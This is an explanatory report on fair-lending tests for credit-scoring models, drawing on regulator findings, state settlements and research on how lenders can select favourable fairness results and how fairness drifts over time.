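If the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points, the next one can't improve on it by more than 10 points, because a gap can't shrink below zero. After 60 models, the expected benefit of another is therefore at most 1.1 points, and after 1,000 it is at most 0.1 points. The lender stops when this ceiling falls below the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of training a model, and it can show the calculation to a court or regulator. But if the lender stops while the ceiling is still high, an examiner can use it to work out how little the lender must value a narrower gap.

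The limit is conservative, and in practice gains run out sooner. Hays and colleagues retrained models on public data about incomes, jobs and New York mortgages. After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the fairness gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Across the models, the gap often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. Training about four million models cost roughly $165.

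A lender shouldn't expect the same results, because each of those models used a sample of only 3,000 people, while a credit model may learn from millions. Hays and colleagues expect larger datasets to cost more to train on and to produce versions that are more alike, so retraining will gain less.

Their guarantee that more retraining won't help also covers only the kind of search the lender ran. A model with different inputs or of a different type could still be fairer. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to argue for comparing several types of model as well as many versions of one. A lender could retrain a random forest 1,000 times and prove that the next one would be no fairer, even though a simple scorecard would have had half the gap.

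## What have investigators found at lenders using scoring models?

A lender that searches for a fairer model and finds none can miss one without knowing it, because few outsiders repeat the search. Federal examiners have sometimes done so. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a January bulletin on recent examinations, describes what its teams of examiners, data scientists, lawyers and economists found at lenders using scoring models.

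### Weak tests at card and car lenders

Examiners compared credit card lenders' approvals and prices by race and found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Certain scoring models contributed to gaps in several card products, especially for Black applicants. Part of the gap seemed to come from how the lenders had built or used their models, which they can change.

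The examiners then tried to build fairer versions of the models with open-source debiasing methods. They kept each lender's credit strategy and type of machine-learning algorithm, so a looser lending policy couldn't account for any improvement. For most of the models reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared able to narrow the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original.

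This is worse for the lenders than a wide gap alone, since a lender can justify a gap if nothing fairer would do the job. But it isn't proof. The CFPB called the alternatives "potential" and told the lenders to search for others, but didn't order them to adopt the ones its staff had built. It gave no figures for how much the gaps narrowed or how close the predictions were, and the dispute at Upstart showed that a few points of error can matter a great deal. It also didn't name the debiasing methods, and some such methods use race data in training, which many lenders' lawyers would have refused to allow.

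The examiners judged the card lenders' compliance systems too weak for the models those systems were supposed to check. The examiners told the lenders to test for gaps and, if they found one, to write down the specific business need the model serves and the benchmark for deciding whether it meets that need. The lenders also had to search for alternatives using methods that match the model's complexity, and record how each alternative affected accuracy and why they made their final choice.

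The benchmark matters most when a lender sets it early. Suppose a lender records that it needs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) of at least 0.48 and that its current model scores 0.50. If the search finds a model with a KS of 0.49 and half the current model's gap, the lender can't easily decide afterward that it needed the extra 0.01. The card lenders had begun to follow the directions by the time the CFPB published its findings.

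Some car lenders' models used more than a thousand inputs, many of them not traditional credit data. The lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before putting them in a model. They kept any input that their analysis found improved accuracy, however slightly. Almost any input can meet that standard, because even a column of random numbers will seem to help a little on the data used to build a model. The lenders also kept some of the inputs they had themselves identified as most predictive of protected traits, without clear evidence of a business reason for using them.

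The examiners also worried about inputs that act as a proxy only in combination. A thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs, so reviewing each pair for one minute would take about four years of full-time work, before starting on groups of three. The CFPB told the lenders to check each input's relationship to creditworthiness and to protected traits before using it, and to look for less discriminatory models. The lenders had sent in proposed policies, which the examiners were still reviewing.

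The car lenders also had not checked whether the reasons they gave in rejection letters were accurate. Examiners told them to test their method for choosing those reasons. An applicant who receives the wrong reason is unlikely to notice an unfair rule.

The CFPB doesn't name the lenders it examines, and it writes "institutions" even when a finding concerns only one. It published no approval rates or ratios. "Most" of the models reviewed could mean three out of four or thirty out of forty, so the findings don't show how common these weaknesses are. The CFPB may not publish similar findings for some time, since it has dropped disparate impact from its regulation.

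### No test at Earnest

Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of never testing its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed in July 2025 to pay the state $2.5 million and change its practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The full terms are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that takes the place of a lawsuit.

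Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. The company's staff chose the inputs and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. Suppose two applicants have the same income and the same clean payment record, but 3 percent of borrowers from one's college default and 12 percent from the other's. The second applicant gets a lower score, and so a higher interest rate or a refusal, because of other borrowers' defaults.

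The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in both approvals and loan terms. Neither document gives the size of the gap, so we can't tell from them whether Earnest would have passed at a threshold of 0.80 or 0.90.

Earnest later built a model for new student loans, designed at least partly to reproduce the company's earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model can look accurate because it copies the old decisions well, including the bad ones.

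The company had a fair lending policy that required someone to certify to the compliance officer, in writing, that each new lending criterion complied. The attorney general alleged that the compliance officer never received any certifications.

The state brought its claims under its consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices. It treated the lack of reasonable safeguards, including the missing tests, as a violation in its own right. It argued in part that Earnest had advertised its underwriting technology, so customers could reasonably expect the company to use it lawfully. No federal statute requires a lender to run these tests, so the state's theory goes further than federal law. No judge has ruled on it, because the case settled. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) called the settlement one of the first state enforcement actions over algorithmic tools with an allegedly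 discriminatory impact.

### The testing duties in the Earnest settlement

Earnest must now test its underwriting models every year, along with its "knockout rules", which reject applicants automatically. It must also define events that trigger an extra test. The agreement's suggested triggers are a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, and changes in regulatory guidance or industry practice. The CFPB's 2026 change to Regulation B seems to count as a trigger.

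A change in who applies isn't on the list. If a new advertising campaign brought in different borrowers in February, after the annual test in January, Earnest could miss a new gap for almost a year.

For every application, Earnest has to record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision and the price, plus the repayment history if it made the loan. It must keep a record of each decision for four years. An internal team oversees the testing, and employees can report concerns about bias to it without repercussions. Earnest had 180 days to review its own compliance, then 90 days to fix any problems and 60 more to report to the attorney general. It then has to file annual reports for three years.

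The agreement doesn't specify a pass mark, a metric or a comparison group, but "any benchmarks" Earnest uses must reflect applicable guidance and best practices. The required records don't include applicants' race or an estimate of it. The agreement also doesn't expressly require a search for less discriminatory alternatives, though Earnest must modify its models as needed to comply with fair lending law. As the agreement is written, the company could adopt a ratio of 0.80 or 0.90, or a comparison of applicants with equal scores, which almost any automated model would pass.

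If Earnest chooses a lax test, the attorney general can demand the raw data on its Massachusetts customers and run a stricter test herself. Earnest also may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any model. Upstart, by contrast, kept an input about colleges and adjusted it.

### Rules and people outside the model

Some of the alleged faults at Earnest had nothing to do with the score. Until June 2023, the company automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, which gives a noncitizen permanent residence. The rule applied at prescreening, before people could submit a full application and before anyone had considered whether they could repay, so a test of the scoring model would have missed them.

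A fairness test might have passed even if it had counted applicants rejected before they reached the model. Suppose 8,000 white and 1,000 Hispanic people apply to a lender with the same rule, which rejects 60 of the Hispanic applicants for not having a green card and none of the white applicants. If the model approves 60 percent of each group's remaining applicants, the overall approval rates are 60 percent for white applicants and 56.4 percent for Hispanic applicants.

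| | Applied | Refused by the rule | Approved by the model | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,000 | 0 | 4,800 | 60.0% |
| Hispanic | 1,000 | 60 | 564 | 56.4% |

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.94, above 0.90, even though the lender refused all 60 people regardless of their finances. A rule that rejects everyone in a small group may barely change the approval rate of the larger group that contains it. To find such a rule, someone has to read the list of rules, and the settlement requires Earnest to keep such a list.

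Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could also in practice override the model on both approvals and prices, although its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. For instance, an underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. In internal messages, staff worried that colleagues were misapplying the adjustments, and some discussed individual underwriters' biases. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

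A lender that allows overrides of its model has to test the final decisions, since the model's recommendations could pass while the overrides created a gap. It also needs a reason on file for each override. Earnest had no practice for recording them, so even if a test had found a gap, the company couldn't have traced it to particular overrides or the reasons for them. Earnest now has to review overrides for fair lending problems every year, if it still allows them.

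### The Apple Card complaints

Investigators cleared the lender in the best-known public accusation against a credit algorithm. In November 2019, a few months after Apple launched its credit card, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson called the card a "sexist program" on Twitter. His credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they shared their assets and her credit score was higher. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a limit 10 times his wife's, according to Fortune (2019). Within days, New York's Department of Financial Services began investigating Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and set the limits.

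The New York Department of Financial Services investigated Apple Card and found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Crowdfund Insider (2021) reported that the department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analyzed underwriting data for about 400,000 New York applicants. It checked separately for disparate treatment, by looking for signs that the bank judged applicants by sex, and for disparate impact, by comparing outcomes. FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports that women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" had comparable results.

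The sample was large enough to detect a very small difference in approval rates between men and women. If half of the 400,000 applicants were women and the bank approved 60 percent of applicants, a gap of about 0.3 percentage points would have been statistically significant. A widespread penalty for women with the same credit records as men would almost certainly have shown up.

The complaints and the finding can both be accurate because lenders score people individually, and a couple who share their finances may have very different credit records. One partner may have the mortgage and the oldest cards in their own name, while the other has only been an authorized user on those cards. Someone with a high credit score can also have a short credit history or little income of their own.

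But the comparison adjusted for credit characteristics. Like any such comparison for an automated model, it could show that the bank treated women no worse than men with the same records, but not whether women as a whole received lower limits, or whether another model would have predicted repayment as well while giving more credit to people whose household accounts were in a spouse's name. A similar problem first led Congress to pass the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

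Banking Dive reports that the department criticized the companies for deficient customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which had undermined trust in the credit decisions. The companies had made approved applicants wait six months before appealing their credit terms, but changed that policy during the investigation. An explanation and a quick appeal would probably have helped a customer with a puzzling credit limit more than a statistical test would have.

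A clean fair lending result doesn't cover the rest of the product. The CFPB later ordered Goldman Sachs to pay $19.8 million to consumers and a $45 million penalty, after finding that the bank had misled people about whether their Apple device purchases would automatically go on an installment plan and about how it would apply refunds. Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty for its part in marketing and servicing the card.

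### State actions in 2026

The largest state settlement of 2026 involving a lender's score was about affordability, and the states did not allege discrimination. Credit Acceptance finances cars for people with poor or limited credit. It gives each loan a score predicting the percentage of the total payments owed that it will collect from all sources. If a borrower financed $12,000 and owed $18,000 in total payments, a score of 60 would mean that the company expected to collect $10,800, less than it had financed.

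The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026) describes allegations that the lender made loans it knew, or should have known, borrowers couldn't afford. In some cases its own score predicted that the borrower wouldn't repay even the principal. Many of those borrowers defaulted and lost their cars.

Credit Acceptance agreed to give borrowers $60 million in cash and $634 million in debt relief. Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026) reported a total of roughly $710 million, which includes $15 million for the states. For some risky loans that fail quickly, the company must forgive 95 percent of the debt and may not sue to collect. It must also warn borrowers about the risk of default before they sign.

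None of this involved a fairness metric. The score may have been quite accurate, and its accuracy was part of the case against the company, which made loans despite having predictions on file that they would fail. An approval ratio would have counted each of these loans as a good result.

No state appears to have announced a discrimination case over a lender's scoring model in 2026, so there are no new test results or ratios to compare with Earnest's. States have mostly been working on the laws that would support such cases. *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers* (Jaworski and Bernstein, 2026) reports that New Jersey's rule took effect on adoption in December 2025. The mortgage bankers suing over it argue that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero. In September, *As feds retreat,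 California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state enforce its lending and housing discrimination laws more actively.

Fourteen attorneys general have also issued guidance, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact claims remain lawful and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute. In *Consumer Financial Enforcement*, a law firm's overview, Raman, Welch and colleagues (2026) see state enforcement growing as federal enforcement shrinks, with fair lending and AI among the areas of focus.

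Some evidence suggests that cases like these change what lenders do. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) studied fair lending actions from 1991 to 2023. After settling claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, mortgage lenders cut their denial rates for Black applicants enough to offset the earlier gap relative to competitors. Other banks in the same city also seemed to change their approval decisions. The cases concerned mortgages, and many came long before machine-learning models, so the effect on a card lender today could be smaller. It could also be larger, since a lender can change one model faster than it can retrain hundreds of loan officers.

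### Would a quarterly test have caught these faults?

The quarterly control described earlier compares approval rates by race, sex and age among applicants who have passed the eligibility rules. It would have detected some of the faults in these cases much better than others.

| Fault found or alleged | Likely result of the quarterly test |
|---|---|
| Card lenders' models widened racial gaps | Could fail, but the lender's weak search might then find nothing |
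| Car lenders didn't review their inputs | No direct effect on the result |
| Earnest's score used college default rates | Could fail, depending on the size of the gap |
| Earnest refused people without green cards | Missed, because the test starts after the rule |
| Earnest's staff overrode the model | Missed if the test uses the model's recommendations |
| Car lenders and Earnest gave unreliable reasons for refusals | Not measured |
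| Credit Acceptance made loans it expected to fail | Counted as good results |

The Apple Card is missing from the table because the investigation found no unlawful discrimination. Of all the cases, it drew the most public attention before anyone had looked at the data. Applicants see their own result and perhaps a spouse's, so they can complain about a surprising difference between two people. They can't see approval rates or whether the lender could have built a fairer model, so they don't complain about those. The CFPB's examiners found the card lenders' problem because they could work with the models without waiting for a complaint.

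Black and colleagues note that recent proposals for dealing with algorithmic discrimination almost entirely omit this power. A state attorney general can obtain the same records by opening an investigation, as Massachusetts did with Earnest, but usually needs a reason to suspect the lender first.

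## Can the same model pass one test and fail another?

The same model can pass one fairness test and fail another on the same applications, depending on which applications the lender counts together. Suppose a lender uses one scoring model for two loans. Product A is for existing customers. Product B is for new customers and has a much stricter cutoff.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | AIR |
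|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 3,200 of 4,000 (80%) | 380 of 500 (76%) | 0.95 |
| Product B | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 420 of 1,500 (28%) | 0.93 |
| Both | 3,500 of 5,000 (70%) | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 0.57 |

Each product passes at 0.90, but the lender's overall approval rate for Black applicants is little more than half the rate for white applicants. Four in five white applicants apply for the loan that is easy to get, compared with only one in four Black applicants. If Black applicants had applied for each product in the same proportions as white applicants, the lender would have approved 66 percent of them. So about 26 points of the 30-percentage-point gap come from differences in which product people apply for, and fewer than 4 come from decisions within each product.

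The separate figures are the right ones for judging how the model treats applicants for each loan. They are also closer to what a borrower has to prove in court, because *Inclusive Communities* requires the borrower to identify a policy that caused the gap, and a lender's total isn't a policy.

The overall figure is the right one for seeing who gets the lender's credit. It can also reveal a policy that neither product's test covers, in this case the looser cutoff for existing customers. That cutoff will favor white applicants if the lender's branches are mostly in white neighborhoods. The lender could measure its effect by rerunning all 7,000 applications with one cutoff. The lender has a business reason for the looser cutoff if existing customers repay better than new ones with the same score. Otherwise, it has no explanation for the 26-point gap.

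How applicants reach a product also matters. If they choose from a clear menu, the mix of applicants in each product is weaker evidence against the lender. If a web page sorts them, the sorting is a decision that needs its own ratio. A page that sent 80 percent of white applicants and 25 percent of Black applicants to product A would have a ratio of 25/80, or 0.31.

Combining products can also hide a gap. Suppose one product approves 80 percent of white and 64 percent of Black applicants, and another approves 20 and 16 percent, so the ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.80 for each. If half of the white applicants and three-quarters of the Black applicants choose the easier product, the lender's overall approval rates are 50 percent for white and 52 percent for Black applicants, and a lender that reported only those totals would pass.

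### Moving the cutoff

In the next example, the model gives 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants the same scores throughout, and only the cutoff changes.

| Minimum score | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| 660 | 500 | 480 | 0.96 |
| 620 | 750 | 630 | 0.84 |
| 580 | 900 | 830 | 0.92 |

The lender passes with a cutoff of 660 but fails at 620 or 700. Raghavan and Kim warn that a firm could choose a cutoff that equalizes approval rates even though the underlying scores strongly favor one group. The difference in scores also matters if the lender uses them to set prices. Among borrowers approved at 660, 60 percent of white borrowers and 44 percent of Black borrowers score at least 700, so a discount for those scores would go mostly to white borrowers.

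Lenders that approve almost everyone will usually pass a test that compares approval rates. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 study that covers only Black and white applicants, reports that lenders outside the Northeast approved 94.1 percent of white applicants and 85.7 percent of Black applicants for home purchase loans in 2018. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white rate is 0.91, which passes a test with a threshold of 0.90. But lenders refused 14.3 percent of Black applicants and 5.9 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 2.4. Under the rule of thumb for refusals in housing cases, a ratio of 1.25 is a warning.

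### Changing the period or the comparison group

A long testing period can average away a recent problem. Say a lender receives 2,000 white and 500 Black applications each quarter and always approves 60 percent of the white applicants. It approves 290, 290 and 285 Black applicants in the first three quarters, then 240 in the fourth, after a change to the model. The fourth quarter's adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.80, but the ratio for the year is 0.92, so an annual test would pass.

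A short test period can include too few applicants for a disparity to be statistically significant. A smaller lender with 400 white and 100 Black applicants a quarter might approve 60 percent and 52 percent of them, respectively, all year. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.87 every quarter, but z is only about 1.5, so the lender passes all four quarterly tests if a failure also requires statistical significance. Over the whole year, z is 2.9 and the lender fails with the same approval rates.

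The lender also has to choose the comparison group. Comparing Black applicants with Asian applicants instead of white applicants can turn a pass into a failure, as in the earlier example, and comparing them with all other applicants can turn a failure into a pass. If a lender approves 60 percent of 8,000 white applicants, 52 percent of 4,000 Hispanic applicants and 53 percent of 2,000 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.88 against white applicants and 0.92 against everyone else. The second ratio is higher because the comparison group includes Hispanic applicants, who also have a low approval rate.

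### Combined groups

Lenders that test race and sex separately can miss a gap that affects only people in a particular combination of groups, such as Black women.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,240 of 2,000 (62%) | 61% |
| Black | 330 of 500 (66%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 57% |
| Both | 61.2% | 59.2% | |

The approval-rate ratio is 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.97 for women, so this lender passes both the race test and the sex test. But it approves Black women at 0.80 times the rate of white men. Black men's high approval rate offsets Black women's low rate in the race test, and white women's high rate offsets it in the sex test.

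The remedy is to test each combination of race and sex. One engineer described this to Black and colleagues for *The Fair Lending Model* as a "2 by 7 matrix", but some of its 14 cells will hold too few people for a useful ratio. Making more comparisons also produces more false alarms, and outside mortgages an error in estimating either race or sex could put someone in the wrong cell.

### D-hacking

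These choices give a lender many ways to find a passing result without making its model any fairer. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps trying analyses until a result looks statistically significant and reports only that one. A d-hacking lender tries many models or measurements and reports the one that looks fairest on a particular sample.

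It doesn't take bad faith, since an honest developer who tries ten versions of a model can also pass by luck.

To demonstrate this, Black, Gillis and Hall used 2,754 mortgage applications from the Boston area and 1,000 German credit records. They trained four common types of model with Fairlearn, a software package that can limit the approval gap between groups, here men and women. For each type, they split the data at random ten times, training on 80 percent and testing on the rest. The table compares the average gap over the ten splits with the gap on the single split where logistic regression looked best.

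| Gap between men and women, in percentage points | Boston, average | Boston, chosen split | Germany, average | Germany, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On average, logistic regression had the widest gap in both places. It had the narrowest gap on the chosen split, so a lender that reported only that split could present its least fair model as its fairest.

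The Boston result is more convincing. The German averages all fall between 8.1 and 9.2 points, so the four models were about equally unfair and there was little difference to hide. Both datasets are also tiny by lending standards. With a German test set of 200 people, chance could easily move the gap by 5 or 6 points. A lender with 100,000 applications would see much smaller swings.

More complex models had the same problem. Among four neural networks trained on the Boston data, the one with the widest average gap (10.8 points) had the narrowest gap on one split (0.7 points). Software that trains models to be fair to combined groups didn't prevent it either. On the German data, logistic regression trained this way had the widest average gap of four models (9.9 points), but its gap on the first split was less than 1 point.

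In another experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested the models on applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural part of the region.

| Gap in percentage points | Suffolk County | More rural area |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 |

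A lender choosing by the Suffolk County results would have picked the random forest, but its gap in the other area was twice the support vector machine's. Logistic regression's accuracy rose from 82 to 92 percent after the move while its gap more than tripled, so a lender tracking only accuracy would have thought the expansion was going well.

### How to make a pass harder to fake

Black, Gillis and Hall's simplest defense is to check fairness the way developers already check accuracy, with repeated data splits and a confidence interval. In their Boston experiment, averaging over ten splits would have revealed the fairness problem with logistic regression.

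They also suggest that a firm record every analysis it runs and commit beforehand to the test it will use. For a lender, that would mean fixing the applicant pool, period, groups, metric and pass mark before seeing any results. They acknowledge that this works less well outside experiments. A lender can look at its old applications before it commits, but not at future ones, which is a good reason to write the plan in March for a test on applications that arrive from April to June.

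A regulator could also test the model on a set of applicants the lender has never seen, much as bank supervisors keep stress test scenarios secret until the test. Firms might eventually tune their models even to a hidden set, so the regulator would have to replace it regularly. Raghavan and Kim see a bigger obstacle in the test data, which must contain every input the model uses, because different firms use different inputs. That would be manageable for models that rely on standard credit bureau records but much harder for a model like Upstart's.

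In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) propose a "multiverse analysis", in which they run the evaluation under many reasonable combinations of design decisions and report all the results. A lender with two defensible options for each of the seven settings in the earlier specification would run 128 tests. Passing 120 would be strong evidence, but passing 40 would suggest that any single pass depended on the settings.

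Black, Gillis and Hall think a firm that claims its model is fair should face scrutiny comparable to what courts apply to a borrower's statistics. The usual pass rule falls well short of that, because it gives lenders with few applicants the benefit of the doubt. To meet a standard like the borrower's, a lender would have to show that the whole confidence interval for its ratio is above the pass mark.

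*Fairness Hacking* (2023) studies deliberate gaming and distinguishes between manipulating how a firm applies one metric and calculating many metrics but reporting only the favorable ones. Mortgage data leave plenty of room for selective reporting. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) show that lenders reject Black and Hispanic applicants much more often than white and Asian applicants, and that Black and Hispanic borrowers also default much more often. A critic can cite the rejection rates and a lender the default rates, and both will be accurate. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) addresses testing for systems that produce text or images, where there may be no approval rate to compare.

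### Why a pass can lapse

Even an honest pass covers only one period's applicants and settings. Suppose a lender's model approves 80 percent of applicants who score at least 650 and 30 percent of the rest. At launch, 60 percent of its 4,000 white applicants and 55 percent of its 1,000 Black applicants score at least 650. The approval rates are 60 and 57.5 percent, for an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.96. Then an advertising campaign doubles the number of Black applicants, many of the new ones with short credit histories, and only 40 percent of the 2,000 score at least 650. The approval rate for Black applicants falls to 50 percent and the AIR to 0.83.

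The lender now fails at 0.90 with the same model and cutoff, even though it is lending to 1,000 Black borrowers instead of 575. It deserves the kind of allowance the 1978 guidelines made for wide recruitment. It should still look for an alternative, because a model built on the old applicants may be inaccurate for the new ones.

A lender can also cause a model that passed to fail later by moving the cutoff, as in the table above, or by raising prices. At banks with a maximum interest rate, like Upstart's partners, a one-point increase in every rate would push some applicants over the limit. If Black applicants are more likely to be just under it, a larger share of them will lose approval. Retraining produces a new model, and the old model's pass doesn't apply to it.

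Staff overrides, like those at Earnest, and rules applied after the model can also create a gap that doesn't appear in the model's results. If the model approves 60 percent of white and 56 percent of Black applicants, its AIR is 0.93. If an identity check then rejects 5 percent of the approved white applicants and 15 percent of the approved Black applicants, the final approval rates are 57 and 47.6 percent, and the AIR is 0.84.

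Loans change the credit scores of the people who get them. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending system that approves two groups equally at launch. If borrowers in one group default more often, their scores fall faster, and over time the same threshold approves fewer of them. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models this by raising a borrower's score after repayment, lowering it after default and adjusting it by another fixed amount after a refusal. In an invented example where repayment adds 10 points and default subtracts 50, a group in which 90 percent of borrowers repay gains an average of 4 points per loan, while a group in which 80 percent repay loses 2. If the groups started with the same scores, an approval test on the next round of applications would find a gap that the previous test didn't.

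Some computer scientists would correct such changes automatically. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) treats fairness as something to measure continuously while a system runs. It suggests that a monitor could occasionally reverse decisions or set different thresholds for different groups, though a US lender couldn't set thresholds by race.

### What happened to the gap over time

The largest test on real credit data comes from Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2022), in *FEAMOE*. They used federal mortgage records to train one neural network for each year from 2007 to 2017, each on 100,000 applications, and tested all the networks on applications from 2016 and 2017. In general, the older the training data, the less accurate the model was and the wider its gaps between men and women in approvals and error rates. Training one model on a sample spread across all the earlier years didn't solve the problem.

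This is good evidence that a model left alone for years can become less fair, but it probably exaggerates what happens at a lender. Few lenders would leave a model untouched for ten years, and the earliest data came from the mortgage crisis, when lending was very different. The networks also predicted whether an applicant got a mortgage, not whether the borrower repaid, so part of the drift may reflect changes in lenders' decisions.

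John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, retrained a credit model each year on all earlier data and tested it on the following year. The racial gap in approvals ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points across the test years. The data cover 2015 to 2024 and appear to be simulated, so this is weak evidence about real lenders.

There is also evidence that fairness can hold steady over time. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data to predict income and tested it on each year through 2018. Its accuracy fell, but the gap between groups in how often it correctly identified high earners stayed almost constant. The effects of moving a model from one state to another were much less predictable. Four years of ordinary change may therefore matter less for fairness than a move to a new market, though predicting income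 isn't the same as predicting default.

Working lenders rarely publish this information, and even the public reports on Upstart left out the exact ratios.

### Monitoring a model in use

Lenders already monitor whether their models' inputs and scores are shifting, often with the population stability index (PSI).

```
PSI = sum over score bands of
      (new share - old share) × ln(new share / old share)
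```

John treated a PSI above 0.25 as a sign of meaningful drift. In the advertising example, the share of all applicants scoring at least 650 fell from 59 to 53 percent, which gives a PSI of 0.013. For Black applicants alone, the PSI is 0.09. Neither value would trigger the usual alert, even though the AIR fell from 0.96 to 0.83, so a lender can't rely on its accuracy monitoring to detect a change in a fairness result.

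The lender has to recalculate the fairness metric itself, using final decisions and including people whom a rule turned away. It should do this for each product and for all products together, and record the model version, cutoffs and prices in force. When the ratio falls, the lender can run the old model with the old settings on the new applicants. If the ratio is still low, the applicants have changed, and if it recovers, the lender's own changes are responsible. Testing on a fixed schedule isn't enough, because the lender can change a cutoff the day after a test. Earnest's settlement adds tests after events such as a model update, and a lender could also test after changing cutoffs or prices or entering a new market.

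On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the model risk framework that banks had followed since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies recommend validating a model before its first use and then monitoring it for as long as it operates. They leave the frequency to the bank. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they needn't validate their models every year.

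Much of this guidance would suit a fairness control. The agencies suggest further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose, which would cover a move into a new market. They want banks to assess risk for each model and for all models together, which would catch the two-product problem. They also expect a bank to monitor a model it bought, even if the vendor won't share the code. But the guidance is about financial risk to the bank and doesn't mention discrimination. It is also voluntary, although the agencies can act against a bank that breaks the law.

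Following the guidance could even make a fairness result out of date. If a model starts to underestimate defaults, the agencies suggest that the bank may need to rebuild it, adjust it or apply an overlay, which is a manual correction to the model's output. Suppose a bank responds by subtracting 40 points from every score and keeps its minimum at 660. This has the same effect as raising the minimum to 700, which lowered the AIR from 0.96 to 0.70 in the earlier table. The bank would have followed the guidance, and nothing in it would prompt the bank to repeat the fairness test.

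The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. In April, the agencies said they planned to ask the public soon about banks' use of AI, including those systems.

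## Does passing the test protect borrowers from harm?

People can still be harmed in at least four ways even if a lender tests every product each quarter, uses final decisions, fixes the settings beforehand and passes every time. The lender may refuse people who would have repaid, overcharge some borrowers, or lend people more than they can repay. Other people may never apply because they expect a refusal.

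An approval ratio bears on only one kind of harm, being refused a loan, and only loosely. A refusal may spare an applicant a debt they couldn't carry or deny them a loan they would have paid back, and both count the same in the ratio. The ratio doesn't cover prices, which need a separate test. A loan that goes bad still counts as a good result, and people who never apply are left out.

### Equal approvals, unequal mistakes

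In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 700 of whom would repay. The lender approves 600 people in each group, so the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 1.00 and the lender passes at any threshold.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 600 |
| Approved and repay | 570 | 480 |
| Approved and default | 30 (5%) | 120 (20%) |
| Good payers refused | 130 of 700 (19%) | 220 of 700 (31%) |

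The lender turns away 31 percent of group B's good payers, compared with 19 percent of group A's, and group B's borrowers default four times as often. If the lender had chosen 600 applicants at random from either group, about 420 of them would have been good payers. Using its model, the lender approves 150 more good payers than that in group A, but only 60 more in group B.

Earlier examples showed that a lender generally can't equalize every metric when groups repay at different rates. Here the groups repay at the same rate, so the lender doesn't have that excuse. If the model worked as well for group B as for group A, approvals and errors would both be equal.

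Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) use the term differential validity for the problem of a lender predicting more accurately for one group than for another. In *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, they imagine a lender that uses a highly accurate score for one group and flips a coin for the other. If half of each group gets a loan, the lender passes a test that compares approval rates, although chance alone decides who gets credit in the second group.

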